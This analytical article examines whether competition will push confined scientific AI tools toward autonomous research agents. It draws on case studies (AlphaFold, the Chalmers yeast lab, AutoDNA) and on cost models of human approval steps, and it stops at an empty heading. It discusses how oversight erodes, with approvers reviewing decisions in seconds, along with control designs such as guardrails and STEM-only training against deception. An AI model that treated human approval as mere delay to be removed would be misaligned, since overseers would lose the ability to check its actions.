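# Competitive pressure to turn scientific AI tools into autonomous research agents

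## Confined tools and autonomous agents in research

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for science range from programs that return a prediction on request to automated laboratories that run a repeated research cycle, in which software chooses an experiment, has robots carry it out, analyses the result and chooses the next one. Confinement means limiting what a research system may do. A confined system usually answers questions and proposes molecules or materials, and people decide what happens next. Supporters hope that this will speed up science without giving software the power to act on its own errors or on goals that nobody meant it to have.

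Competition puts the hope in doubt. Firms race each other to new drugs and materials, and governments want the industries that grow from them. If one laboratory automates the whole research cycle and makes a discovery sooner or more cheaply, a rival that keeps people in charge of each step may lose the patent and with it the market. Confined systems may well be safer, but their safety helps little if the laboratories using them lose such contests, because other systems will be doing the research.

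### Tool and agent

The usual statement of the contrast comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of very capable AI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. He wrote the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well, whereas the agent executes A.

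In drug research, P might be how tightly a molecule binds to a protein and A the synthesis of a particular compound. A tool displays the recipe for the compound, whereas an agent sends it to a laboratory robot. Current research agents take many such actions towards a goal set by people, planning the steps and carrying them out themselves.

Karnofsky saw the small difference between tools and agents as a source of safety. Wherever programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can make the system display its results instead of acting on them, so people can inspect the reasoning before anything happens. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about this part of his essay, commenters replied that anyone who has a tool can also turn it into an agent fairly easily, and that speed and capability would give people strong reasons to do so.

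Science also exposes a weakness in the definition. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed. It may have a short list of safe ways to fetch more, and otherwise it tells people what it lacks. He expected that people would in time let such a system skip particular steps of human review, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. For a route planner this is a small exception. In a laboratory, most of the work is collecting data, since every experiment does so, and the exception could grow to cover nearly everything the system does.

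### Four limits under one name

The word "tool" suggests a single switch between safe and unsafe. Confinement in a laboratory covers at least four limits, which people can impose or lift separately:

- No power to act: the system cannot operate equipment, place orders or change anything outside its own output.
- No choice of the next experiment: people pick from what the system proposes.
- No choice of the question: people decide what the research is about.
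- No open-ended resources or connections: the system has a fixed allowance of money, computing power and materials, and little or no access to outside networks.

Existing systems are confined in some ways and not in others. The Virtual Lab is a group of agents built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. The agents designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, in simulated meetings, and laboratory tests found some that worked. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a person set the agenda, fixed the scripts for the software tools and ran the tests. The agents had wide freedom in design but no power to act. The same survey mentions a mobile robotic chemist that ran 688 experiments over eight days and improved a photocatalyst, a material that drives reactions with light, by a factor of six. The robot acted on the physical world, but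 within a question its builders had fixed. In self-driving laboratories generally, software likewise chooses, runs and analyses experiments within a set domain.

An agent's resources and its supervision can also vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes one agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, and another that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. It is hard to say which is more confined without specifying whether the limit is on tools or on acting unsupervised.

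Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, used the term normal science for solving problems inside an accepted framework without questioning the framework. A research system may choose freely among thousands of these problems, such as which gene does what or which compound blocks which enzyme, and never test whether the framework is right. How much this restriction limits discovery depends on the field. *Representation of research hypotheses*, a paper from the Robot Scientist project, says that most discoveries in biomedicine are factual, for example that a gene has a certain function or that a drug cures a certain disease. On that view, a system restricted to normal science could still make most of the discoveries that a drug company would pay for.

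Ross King, whose group built the project's machines, puts more weight on what such a system would miss. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) accepts that language-model systems can now take computational research from idea to manuscript, but finds their insights largely incremental and argues that true insight requires spotting fundamental anomalies and changing paradigms. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, likewise reserve the top of their four-level scale for future systems that would invent new frameworks, instruments and methods. If both points hold, commercial pressure to automate the choice of the next experiment should be stronger than pressure to automate the choice of framework, since a firm trying to treat a disease seldom needs a new scientific paradigm.

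### Measuring autonomy

King's paper, from August 2026, also offers a scale of six levels. They measure how far people intervene in the scientific process.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Performs requested calculations, searches or transformations | Form the question, the hypotheses, the experiments and the conclusions |
| 1: task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
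| 2: workflow autonomy | Joins several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme, and repeatedly select, transfer information or approve |
| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a set question and experimental space | Specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4: research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions, within a broad domain | Specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
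| 5: open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and runs extended programmes | Do not intervene in the process of discovery |

King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, reliability and risk, because a system at autonomy level 3 may make an important discovery while one at level 5 produces trivial or wrong work. A highly capable system may also stay under close supervision for safety or legal reasons. This distinction matters for the argument about competition, which would be moot if greater capability simply meant greater autonomy.

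King defines a tool differently from Karnofsky. He writes of the cycle from knowledge to hypothesis to experiment and back, "Any break in that loop returns the system to the status of a tool." A robot that carries out one synthesis on a program's command is part of an agent by Karnofsky's test, because the program executed the action, but the arrangement is still a tool by King's test if nothing feeds the result into the next hypothesis.

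Feng and colleagues grade all kinds of AI agents by which of five roles the user has. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. When the user is a consultant, the agent takes the lead and asks for feedback and preferences. When the user is an approver, the agent returns to the user only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. To show that developers can choose among these roles, Feng and colleagues describe how one hypothetical agent would work with a user in each of them, keeping its model, tools and environment the same.

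The roles describe what people do while the AI works, which King's levels leave open. A level 3 laboratory might run from Monday to Friday with people only observing, or it might have a human approval step, where the work waits until a person agrees to it. Whether that step protects anyone depends on what the person does. Feng and colleagues remark that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

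### Three cases on the scale

AlphaFold, the best-known AI system in science, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins. It performs no experiments and does not revise itself when a prediction fails. People supply the sequence and decide what to use the structure for, so all four limits hold. Level 1 fits it best, though one could argue for level 0, since each prediction is a calculation that somebody requested. King counts prediction among the most visible successes of AI in science, which suggests that confined systems can be valuable.

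A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg is much more autonomous. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, used it to study baker's yeast. Inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit logical rules from examples, extracted 735 rules from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast genes, chemicals and traits. A statistical model then linked the rules to measured amino-acid levels in mutant strains, which produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. One rule, for instance, connected poor resistance to lithium with low levels of the amino acid arginine inside the cell, which suggested that extra arginine would restore resistance.

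The software then picked the hypotheses with the greatest weight for the amino acids under test, along with a negative control for each, a second amino acid that should not have the same effect. According to *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), a Russian news account, one language-model agent drafted an experimental plan, another selected the best version and a third turned it into instructions for the equipment. The drafting agent ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Robots mixed the chemicals and grew the cultures for about 20 hours, and instruments measured growth and the chemical contents of the cells.

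Two of the seven predictions in the first round were correct for growth. Arginine made caffeine more harmful to the yeast, and glutamate made the cells more sensitive to the compound spermine. Arginine did not help against lithium. Lysine protected cells from a high concentration of sugar, although the rule had predicted harm.

The most interesting result came after glutamate failed to affect resistance to formic acid as the system had predicted. A further statistical analysis searched that experiment's chemical data for better candidates and ranked them. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked candidate in stock. A new experiment showed that it partly protected the yeast, with about 7% more growth for each added millimolar, although both substances are highly toxic on their own, which may have distorted the measurement. The paper shows only one complete research cycle, and The Brighter Side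 of News, in *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, reports that researchers fed the data back in.

People also defined the scope, prepared stock solutions, moved some plates between machines, carried scripts and data between computers that had no network connection, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needed no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limits. In remarks carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Cercetătorii suedezi au creat un „om de știință artificial”*, Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, described the system as generating new knowledge instead of merely supporting decisions.

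This is a level 3 system by design because it selects, runs and analyses experiments to answer a question that people have set. In daily operation it keeps some features of level 2. King's definition of that level mentions human transfer of information and human approval, and the Chalmers staff supplied both. The system now chooses the next experiment and can take most actions itself. The missing network connections limit it, but they look more like an inconvenience of the building than a safeguard.

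The researchers treat the remaining manual steps as chores that could in principle be automated, including the safety review, the only step that requires human approval. Better robotics could move the plates, and additional software agents could review safety by checking proposals against chemical databases and internal rules, though the paper calls this an area of active development.

The third case is a hypothetical successor to the Chalmers system, with a yearly budget and an instruction to do useful biology. Suppose it found that no rule in its database explained a cluster of odd results, dropped its work on amino acids, invented a new measurement method and spent a year on the problem. It would then be a level 5 system, or level 4 if people confined it to yeast metabolism and it chose only subsidiary questions there. King writes that no existing system matches the breadth, depth and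 open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that present systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important. The owners of a level 5 system could still partly confine it by capping its budget and keeping it off outside networks.

### The argument from competition

The claim that competition will defeat confinement needs four premises.

1. Autonomy brings an advantage in research, through speed, cost or the quality of the results.
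2. The advantage is large enough to decide contests between firms or between states.
3. Rivals can take up autonomy when they see it working.
4. The restraints on them, such as law, liability and their own caution, are too weak to stop them.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, defends the first premise at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern expects confined systems to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, gives a shorter version of the argument, saying that companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Neither claim establishes the second premise, because a laboratory might finish its experiments in half the time and still bring a drug to patients only slightly earlier, if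 most of the delay comes from other steps.

Karnofsky had already responded in 2012 to a version of this argument, which held that people would build agents to outrace other teams. He did not deny that they might, but answered that the danger would then call for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His answer makes the fourth premise the main point of dispute.

The third premise seems to hold more easily for software than for laboratories. In the discussion of his essay, one commenter compared agents to the atomic bomb, which people built once they knew they could. Another replied that nobody, as far as anyone knows, has built a cobalt bomb, but conceded that such weapons require huge infrastructure and political will, while an agent might require only knowledge and a powerful enough computer. Autonomous research on yeast or catalysts falls between bombs and software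 agents, because a rival who copies the code still has to buy the robots and the mass spectrometer.

The argument works only if all four premises hold for the same limit. For example, competition might take away people's choice of the next experiment but leave them the choice of the question, or it might put robots under software control without connecting them to an outside network. The following sections test each premise against evidence from drug companies, automated laboratories and governments.

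## Time and cost saved by removing people from the research cycle

Gwern defends the first premise, that autonomy brings an advantage, partly on economic grounds. A person takes about as long to check a machine's work this year as last year, while the machine keeps getting faster. Checking is a small share of the total time when the machine is slow, but it eventually takes up most of that time, and the machine mostly sits idle.

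The clearest example in the essay is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If human oversight causes half the delay in a program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the overall speed. Gwern concludes that a trading firm can't involve many people in these decisions and stay profitable, and links this to Knight Capital's heavy losses. When a program goes wrong at that speed, people struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

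### Amdahl's law in the laboratory

The rule behind the trading example is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps the whole only in proportion to the time that part took:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If the whole process originally took one unit of time, the new total is 1 − p for the unchanged part plus p/s for the improved part. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p). The maximum speed-up is 2 for a step that takes half the time and about 1.11 for a step that takes a tenth of it. The latter is a gain of 11%, which Gwern gives as 10%.

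In a hypothetical lab, robots start an experiment at noon on Monday and finish 20 hours later, which is about as long as the yeast cultures grew at Chalmers. A scientist looks at the result and approves the next experiment at noon on Wednesday, so the cycle takes 48 hours, including 28 hours of waiting. If software chose and started the next experiment immediately, the cycle would take 20 hours and run 2.4 times as fast.

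Suppose the laboratory then buys robots that finish the experiment in 5 hours. With the scientist still in place, the cycle falls only from 48 hours to 33, so robots that are four times faster make the research about 1.45 times faster. Faster machines also increase the gain from removing the scientist, which would now speed up the cycle 6.6 times, compared with 2.4 times before.

Gwern expects that owners will eventually accept a replacement that is worse than a person in many respects, if it is much faster or cheaper. With the 20-hour experiment, the unsupervised laboratory would keep pace with the supervised one even if it wasted seven of every twelve experiments. But it would have to pay for the chemicals in all twelve, so removing supervision makes sense only if experiments are cheap or time is very valuable.

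A laboratory could also shorten the cycle while keeping the scientist. Reading the result may take an hour, and the other 27 hours of the delay are nights, meetings and other work. If someone on call answered within four hours, the cycle would take 24 hours, half the original time, and a human would still approve each step. Removing the person altogether would then make the cycle only 1.2 times faster. Scientists could also approve a range of experiments in advance and have the software stop only before going outside that range. These measures cost money, and they help less as machines get faster, because a four-hour wait turns a five-hour experiment into a nine-hour cycle. But much of the delay in the original example comes from how the laboratory organises its staff, and managers can fix that without giving up control.

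Gwern sees economic advantages in agents besides speed. Removing people may also remove a source of errors. In advanced chess, where players consult chess programs, the human partner at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice. For example, a driver who asks for directions would usually rather be at the destination. Gwern therefore expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, but grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption.

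### Why a faster laboratory may not bring a much faster drug

Amdahl's law applies a second time when the research cycle is only one part of a longer process. Suppose that a drug takes 12 years from the first idea to approval, and that repeated laboratory cycles fill 3 of them. If those cycles run 2.4 times faster, they take 1.25 years and the whole programme takes 10.25 years, a speed-up of 1.17 times. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the programme would take 9 years, a speed-up of 1.33 times.

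Most of the remaining time goes to work that laboratory robots cannot speed up. Doctors have to recruit patients, give them the drug, and wait long enough to see whether it helps or harms them, and regulators then have to examine the results. The exact lengths of these stages are not very important. In a talk included in the meeting report *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*, Graham Wylie of the Medical Research Network said that companies spend the money for developing a drug over about seven years. If three years of laboratory cycles came before those seven, automating them would cut the total from 10 years to 8.25, a speed-up of 1.21 times. If the laboratory cycles took no time at all, the speed-up would be 1.43 times.

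A small gain in speed could still be worth a lot of money. Wylie looked at companies with a single product, to exclude the cost of failed drugs, and put the average cost of development at $200 million to $400 million. He simplified this to $29 million a year, or $112,000 a day. The daily figure works only with about 260 working days in a year. Both figures fit the bottom of his range and would double at the top. With roughly 7,000 experimental drugs in development at any time, he estimated that cutting one day from each drug's trials would save the industry about $780 million.

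Wylie was arguing for decentralised clinical trials, and his $112,000 is an average rate of spending. A firm that finishes a day earlier may save less than that, because it may still have to pay for the same doses, scans and laboratory tests. The figure also leaves out the sales gained by reaching the market sooner, which could be worth more than the spending avoided. The figure is a poor guide to the value of faster laboratory work. At Wylie's yearly rate, the 1.75 years saved in the 12-year example would come to about $51 million, but only if early research costs as much per year as the rest of the programme and the spending stops when the work ends.

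*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, a study of the years 2000 to 2018, uses an earlier estimate that spending before human trials equals 44.6% of spending on the trials, or about 31% of the total. If this early work were free, a firm could develop about 1.45 times as many drugs on the same budget. Autonomous laboratories would save less because they still use materials and equipment. The study cautions that data on early costs are sparse. It also attributes to this stage a disproportionately high share of capitalised costs, which include what the money could have earned elsewhere. Money spent early is tied up longest, so finishing the laboratory work sooner would also save some of this cost.

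The second premise, that the advantage is large enough to decide contests, depends on where the contest ends. Two firms racing to sell a drug must both complete clinical trials, and a lead of 1.75 years is a modest share of the 12-year total. But if the first firm to patent a molecule can shut the other out, the contest may end before any patient takes the drug. The relevant comparison is then 3 years with 1.25, because the time spent on trials no longer matters to the outcome. A firm may therefore feel strong pressure to automate its laboratory even though patients would hardly notice the difference.

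Materials research doesn't require clinical trials, but a new catalyst or battery material still needs a factory that can make it and tests of how long it lasts. If laboratory cycles filled 80% of the development time, running them 2.4 times faster would make the whole process about 1.9 times faster, and no laboratory speedup could make it more than 5 times faster. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned it. Measuring speed before anyone has checked the results can overstate an autonomous lab's lead, because some of the time saved during the work is spent afterwards finding out what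 went wrong.

Experiments involve the least waiting in software engineering, where they often mean changing a program and running a test, without growing cells or recruiting patients. If the test takes 10 minutes and an engineer takes another 50 to look at the result, removing the engineer makes the cycle six times faster. By this reasoning, the pressure to remove people should be greatest in software, weaker in materials and weakest in drugs, at least where firms compete to reach the market.

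### Gains that a confined system can also offer

A project's duration depends on how many experiments it needs and how long each one takes. Removing the wait for people shortens each cycle, while choosing better experiments reduces the number of cycles. A system can choose better experiments without being able to run them itself, since people can carry out the ones it recommends.

Researchers measure the effect of better choices with the acceleration factor. They set a target, such as a catalyst of a certain activity, and count the experiments needed to reach it under two methods:

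acceleration factor = experiments with the reference method / experiments with the learning algorithm

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 33 reported comparisons and found that the reference method needed 1.3 to 100 times as many experiments as the self-driving lab's method, with a median of 6. These ratios count experiments rather than hours, and the reference method was usually random choice or an evenly spaced grid, which experts seldom use, so the median does not show that self-driving labs finish research six times sooner than scientists do. Only 7 of the 33 comparisons used new physical experiments for both methods. The others replayed the search on tables of old results or ran it on computer models. The ratio of 100, for example, came from a simulated search for metal films, in which the algorithm needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random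 samples.

The result also depends on the target. In a search for tough plastic structures, an algorithm called BEAR needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search to match the best structure in the grid. When the target was instead the best structure BEAR had found, the factor rose to 56.25.

Two of the 33 comparisons involved people, and both gave a factor of 1.3. In one, a simulated search for the best temperature at which to make a material, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. This problem was easy for people because only one quantity varied. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage of algorithms tends to grow with the number of variables. In the other comparison, on battery electrolytes, random search reportedly beat people by a factor of 1.3, and a learning algorithm beat random search by a factor of 6. If both factors referred to the same target,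 the algorithm would have been nearly eight times as efficient as the people.

One study compared 50 expert chemists with an algorithm at raising the yield of a reaction with ten variables. Both chose from experiments whose results the researchers already had. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The algorithm did not operate any equipment, so a chemist could have checked each suggestion, rejected any that looked dangerous and carried out the rest.

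*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, describes a project in which a company's control system selected experiments to improve an enzyme test and a government's robotic laboratory carried them out. The project had to test only 7% of the possible combinations. A person could have passed the selections to the laboratory without changing that percentage, although the work would have taken longer.

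The loss from confinement therefore depends on how well people already chose experiments. The table applies the earlier 48-hour cycle to an invented project that would need 60 experiments without an algorithm.

| Acceleration factor | Experiments needed | Duration with a 28-hour wait | Duration without the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (people choose alone) | 60 | 120 days | 50 days |
| 1.3 | 46 | 92 days | 38 days |
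| 6 | 10 | 20 days | 8 days |

If the algorithm cuts research time by a factor of 6, a confined system that only gives advice saves 100 days, and removing the scientist saves 12 more. If the factor is only 1.3, the advice saves 28 days and removing the scientist saves another 54. In both cases, a rival that uses the same algorithm without waiting for a scientist finishes 2.4 times sooner, but a 12-day lead will decide fewer contests than a 54-day lead.

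Learning algorithms can also increase how often someone has to decide. A scientist who tests a fixed grid can plan all the experiments at the start and run many side by side. A learning algorithm needs each result, or batch of results, before it can choose what to test next. The researchers then run fewer experiments but may have more decisions to approve.

This effect weakens when experiments become very cheap. Adesiji and colleagues also looked at the enhancement factor, which is the algorithm's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments. It typically peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because even random choice eventually finds good conditions. A laboratory that can afford to run nearly every possible experiment therefore gains little from choosing them carefully, and can let people plan them all in advance.

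### Running more projects at once

The single project in the example so far uses the robots for 20 hours out of every 48. If the laboratory runs a second project while the robots would otherwise be idle, they work for 40 hours out of 48 and the output doubles, with the scientist still approving each experiment. Neither project finishes sooner. A firm that wants one particular drug before its rivals will care how long that project takes, but a laboratory that sells experiments to many customers may care more about how many it completes and what each one costs.

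AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, is the most elaborate recent attempt to run a laboratory in this way. A user types a request, and a group of language-model agents searches the literature, checks which reagents are in stock, writes a procedure, turns it into code for the instruments and revises the procedure based on the results. The system can coordinate more than 20 types of instrument. 中村 (2026) notes in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that people restock the system and maintain the machines.

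Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, an earlier account of AutoDNA by its developers, measured how much time the system saved by combining jobs. In a task to improve a method of making DNA with enzymes, the agents merged similar procedures so that the robots could fill many tubes in one movement. This cut the work from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7, a factor of 3.6. In another test, three users asked for different experiments at the same time, and two of them needed the same heater. The software moved one experiment to a different instrument that could hold the same temperature. The three jobs together took 303.9 minutes, compared with 472.7 in a queue, and the heater was busy 79% of the time instead of 55%. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) gives a speed-up of 3.2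 for running procedures together in the version in *Nature*.

In these two tests, Wu and colleagues compared AutoDNA with the same laboratory doing one job after another. They did not time it against human staff, so the results give little evidence of what the laboratory gained by removing people. Most of the measured gain came from scheduling, which a program could do just as well if scientists approved every procedure before it joined the queue.

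The case for taking scientists out of the cycle is stronger when there are many projects. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes SAMPLE, a protein-design laboratory in which four agents each tried to make an enzyme that tolerates heat. Each agent designed proteins, sent the designs to robots for testing and used the results to improve its next designs. The agents searched in different ways, but all four quickly found heat-tolerant enzymes. If a scientist had to approve every round, four searches would take four times as much of that scientist's attention as one, and a laboratory running four hundred searches would need a large staff just to read proposals.

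Gwern describes the same problem in the American drone programme. The Air Force came to rely on drones so heavily that it struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them, and Gwern sees signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. A laboratory that grows faster than its staff may likewise still formally require human approval, but with staff spending only a few seconds on each decision.

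The cost of supervision depends on how many experiments each decision covers. Ginkgo Bioworks, which offers automated laboratories to customers, claims in *What is an autonomous lab?* that many automated systems are underused because their designers built them for only one or two procedures. Idle equipment makes each experiment more expensive because fewer experiments share its price. In a February announcement, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) quotes its co-founder Reshma Shetty as expecting more and more experiments to run in autonomous laboratories where reagents and consumables make up most of the cost. The company has a commercial interest in both claims, and neither is an independent measurement of what a laboratory saves.

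If Shetty is right, however, the last few people in the process add little cost. When OpenAI's GPT-5 ran an experiment in Ginkgo's laboratory, it tested 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. A scientist paid $100 an hour who spent eight hours reviewing each round would have added about 13 cents to the cost of each mixture. A 28-hour wait after every round would have added a week to a project that took six months according to Ginkgo, or two months according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

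Approving every action would take far more time. In the longest run that Wu and colleagues describe, AutoDNA stored a 46-byte quotation in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back without error. It used 25 instruments and carried out 9,365 steps in 162.9 hours, about one a minute, while people only refilled the reagents. If a scientist had taken 28 hours to approve the whole plan at the start, the job would have lasted 17% longer. If someone had spent one minute approving each step while the machines waited, it would have lasted almost twice as long, and the laboratory would have needed a person at the screen day and night for nearly two weeks.

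## Whether agents do better research than people using tools

Besides arguing that agents are faster and cheaper than tools, Gwern expects them to give better answers, because training a system to act also trains it to choose what to study. If this is right, a laboratory that limits its AI to being a tool will fall behind even in fields where speed matters little.

### Learning from chosen data

Some training examples are more useful than others. A program trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from a second cat photo than from another dog photo. In active learning, the program selects the examples that would teach it most. Gwern cites a toy problem in which active learning reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

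Suppose a material changes structure at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A laboratory that tests every degree needs about 1,000 samples. A second laboratory that starts at 500, checks which side the change is on, and keeps halving the remaining range needs 10, because ten halvings divide the range into 1,024 parts. To find the temperature to within a tenth of a degree, the first laboratory needs about 10,000 samples and the second needs 14. Real experiments are noisy and have more variables, so the gains are usually much smaller.

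Gwern finds the same principle at every level of a neural network. Attention mechanisms let a network spend more of its computation on the relevant parts of an input. Other methods let it choose how long to work on a hard case, which examples to train on and even which network design to use. At the outermost level, the system acts on its surroundings and learns from the results. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by training on records of human games. It then played against itself, explored positions absent from those records, and became better than any human.

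Human records also rarely show what happens after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. A model trained on those records may therefore fail badly outside routine use. Gwern grants that systems that learn by acting are harder to build, need more computing power to train and sometimes need more data, but argues that they end up better, probably by a growing margin as tasks get harder.

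Much of this learning is compatible with confinement, though. Attention and AlphaGo's games against itself both run inside a computer. A developer can let a system choose its own training examples and still keep it away from laboratory robots. Confinement limits learning mainly when a system needs more trials than people can carry out and no simulator can replace those trials. Gwern's example of a robot arm that learns to grip comes close to this. Random movements almost never end in a grip, so the arm has to try, learn and try again many times. Chemistry and biology also lack simulators as exact as the rules of Go.

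### When an agent does worse than a tool

Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can do everything a tool does, simply by taking no action except to communicate. Let A be the set of ways in which an agent can behave, T the smaller set open to a tool, and V(x) the value of behaving in way x. Then:

max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T

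This holds because everything in T is also in A. But the inequality compares the best behaviour in each set, and training doesn't always find it. Gwern attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and it has to look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. An agent that orders ten more experiments when it should have reported an ambiguous result does worse than a tool that can't order experiments.

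V also has to include accidents. Suppose that scientists with a tool produce results worth $10 million a year, and that an agent produces $12 million but has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $300 million. The expected loss is $3 million a year, which leaves the agent worth $9 million, less than the scientists with the tool. A perfectly informed agent would foresee the accident and hold back, but a real agent learns from trials, which will rarely include an accident that happens once in a hundred years. The firm may still prefer the agent if it would pay only $100 million of the damage and the rest would be external harm, which falls on other people. The agent would then be worth $11 million a year to the firm.

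The proof also compares an agent with a tool alone, when the actual alternative to an agent is a scientist using a tool. This limitation matters more for competition between laboratories. The scientist may do things that neither the agent nor the tool can, such as noticing that a measurement looks too clean. The proof applies to this comparison only if the agent can also do whatever the scientist does.

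Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, argues that once people can build human-level agents, those agents will beat combinations of humans and tools in every important competition, including those for money and knowledge. He thinks agency compounds because an agent can plan to get better at planning by gathering knowledge and resources. He finds futures in which tools do the same jobs better and more cheaply very implausible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was less sure, and gave a 20% chance that agents would not be useful enough to create an incentive to build them.

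Kokotajlo's claim assumes an agent that can do everything the scientist does. In that case the scientist adds little except delay, and the conclusion follows almost directly. A drug company can't use the claim to decide whether to remove its scientists while agents still lack some of those scientists' abilities.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, disputes Gwern's account of where intelligence comes from. He argues that training a model to predict fixed data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. About 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, the model that ChatGPT first used, went into such training, and a light adapter on top made it a useful chatbot. If Barak is right, agents would get most of their intelligence from very large models that are not agents themselves. He accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them and that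 humans need not always be in the loop, and he doesn't claim that society could get the same economic benefits from tools alone.

Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, so the 99.9% figure no longer describes the leading systems. Even if Barak is right about the source of intelligence, his argument gives confinement only limited support. It suggests that a confined model can be nearly as intelligent as an agent, but also that turning such a model into an agent takes few resources, which makes it easier for a rival to do so.

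### Three designs for useful non-agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes one of several proposed ways to get the benefits of advanced AI without building a general agent. Drexler proposed many separate services, each with a bounded task, a fixed budget and a stopping point. One service might design a molecule and another plan its synthesis. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep improving without a single system that pursued long-term goals. Gwern lists the work as an opposing view, in which narrow tools win economically despite the benefits of agency.

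Drexler's services can act within their tasks, so his design limits their resources and goals more than their actions. Its weak point is coordination, because a person or a program has to decide which service runs next. If people decide, the delays described in the last section return, and if software makes these decisions over a whole project, the collection of services starts to behave like an agent.

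Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger included "STEM AI" in a 2020 overview of eleven proposals for safe advanced AI. The proposal is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internal workings for signs that it is modelling anything else. A system that has never learned how people think should be less able to deceive them. Hubinger saw competitiveness as one of the biggest difficulties, because such a model would be useless for most jobs, but he added that solving problems such as protein folding might be valuable enough to make up for this. AlphaFold is a fairly good example of what he hoped for. The research agents described below take the opposite approach, running on language models trained on vast amounts of human writing.

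In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own and would not act. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power should make the answers more accurate and also safer, because the system would become less overconfident. Scientists could use it to plan experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents, estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. This would keep the judge of an action separate from the system that proposes it, but someone would still have to install the guardrail and accept its refusals. The 2025 paper set out a research plan and did not test a working Scientist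 AI against agents.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

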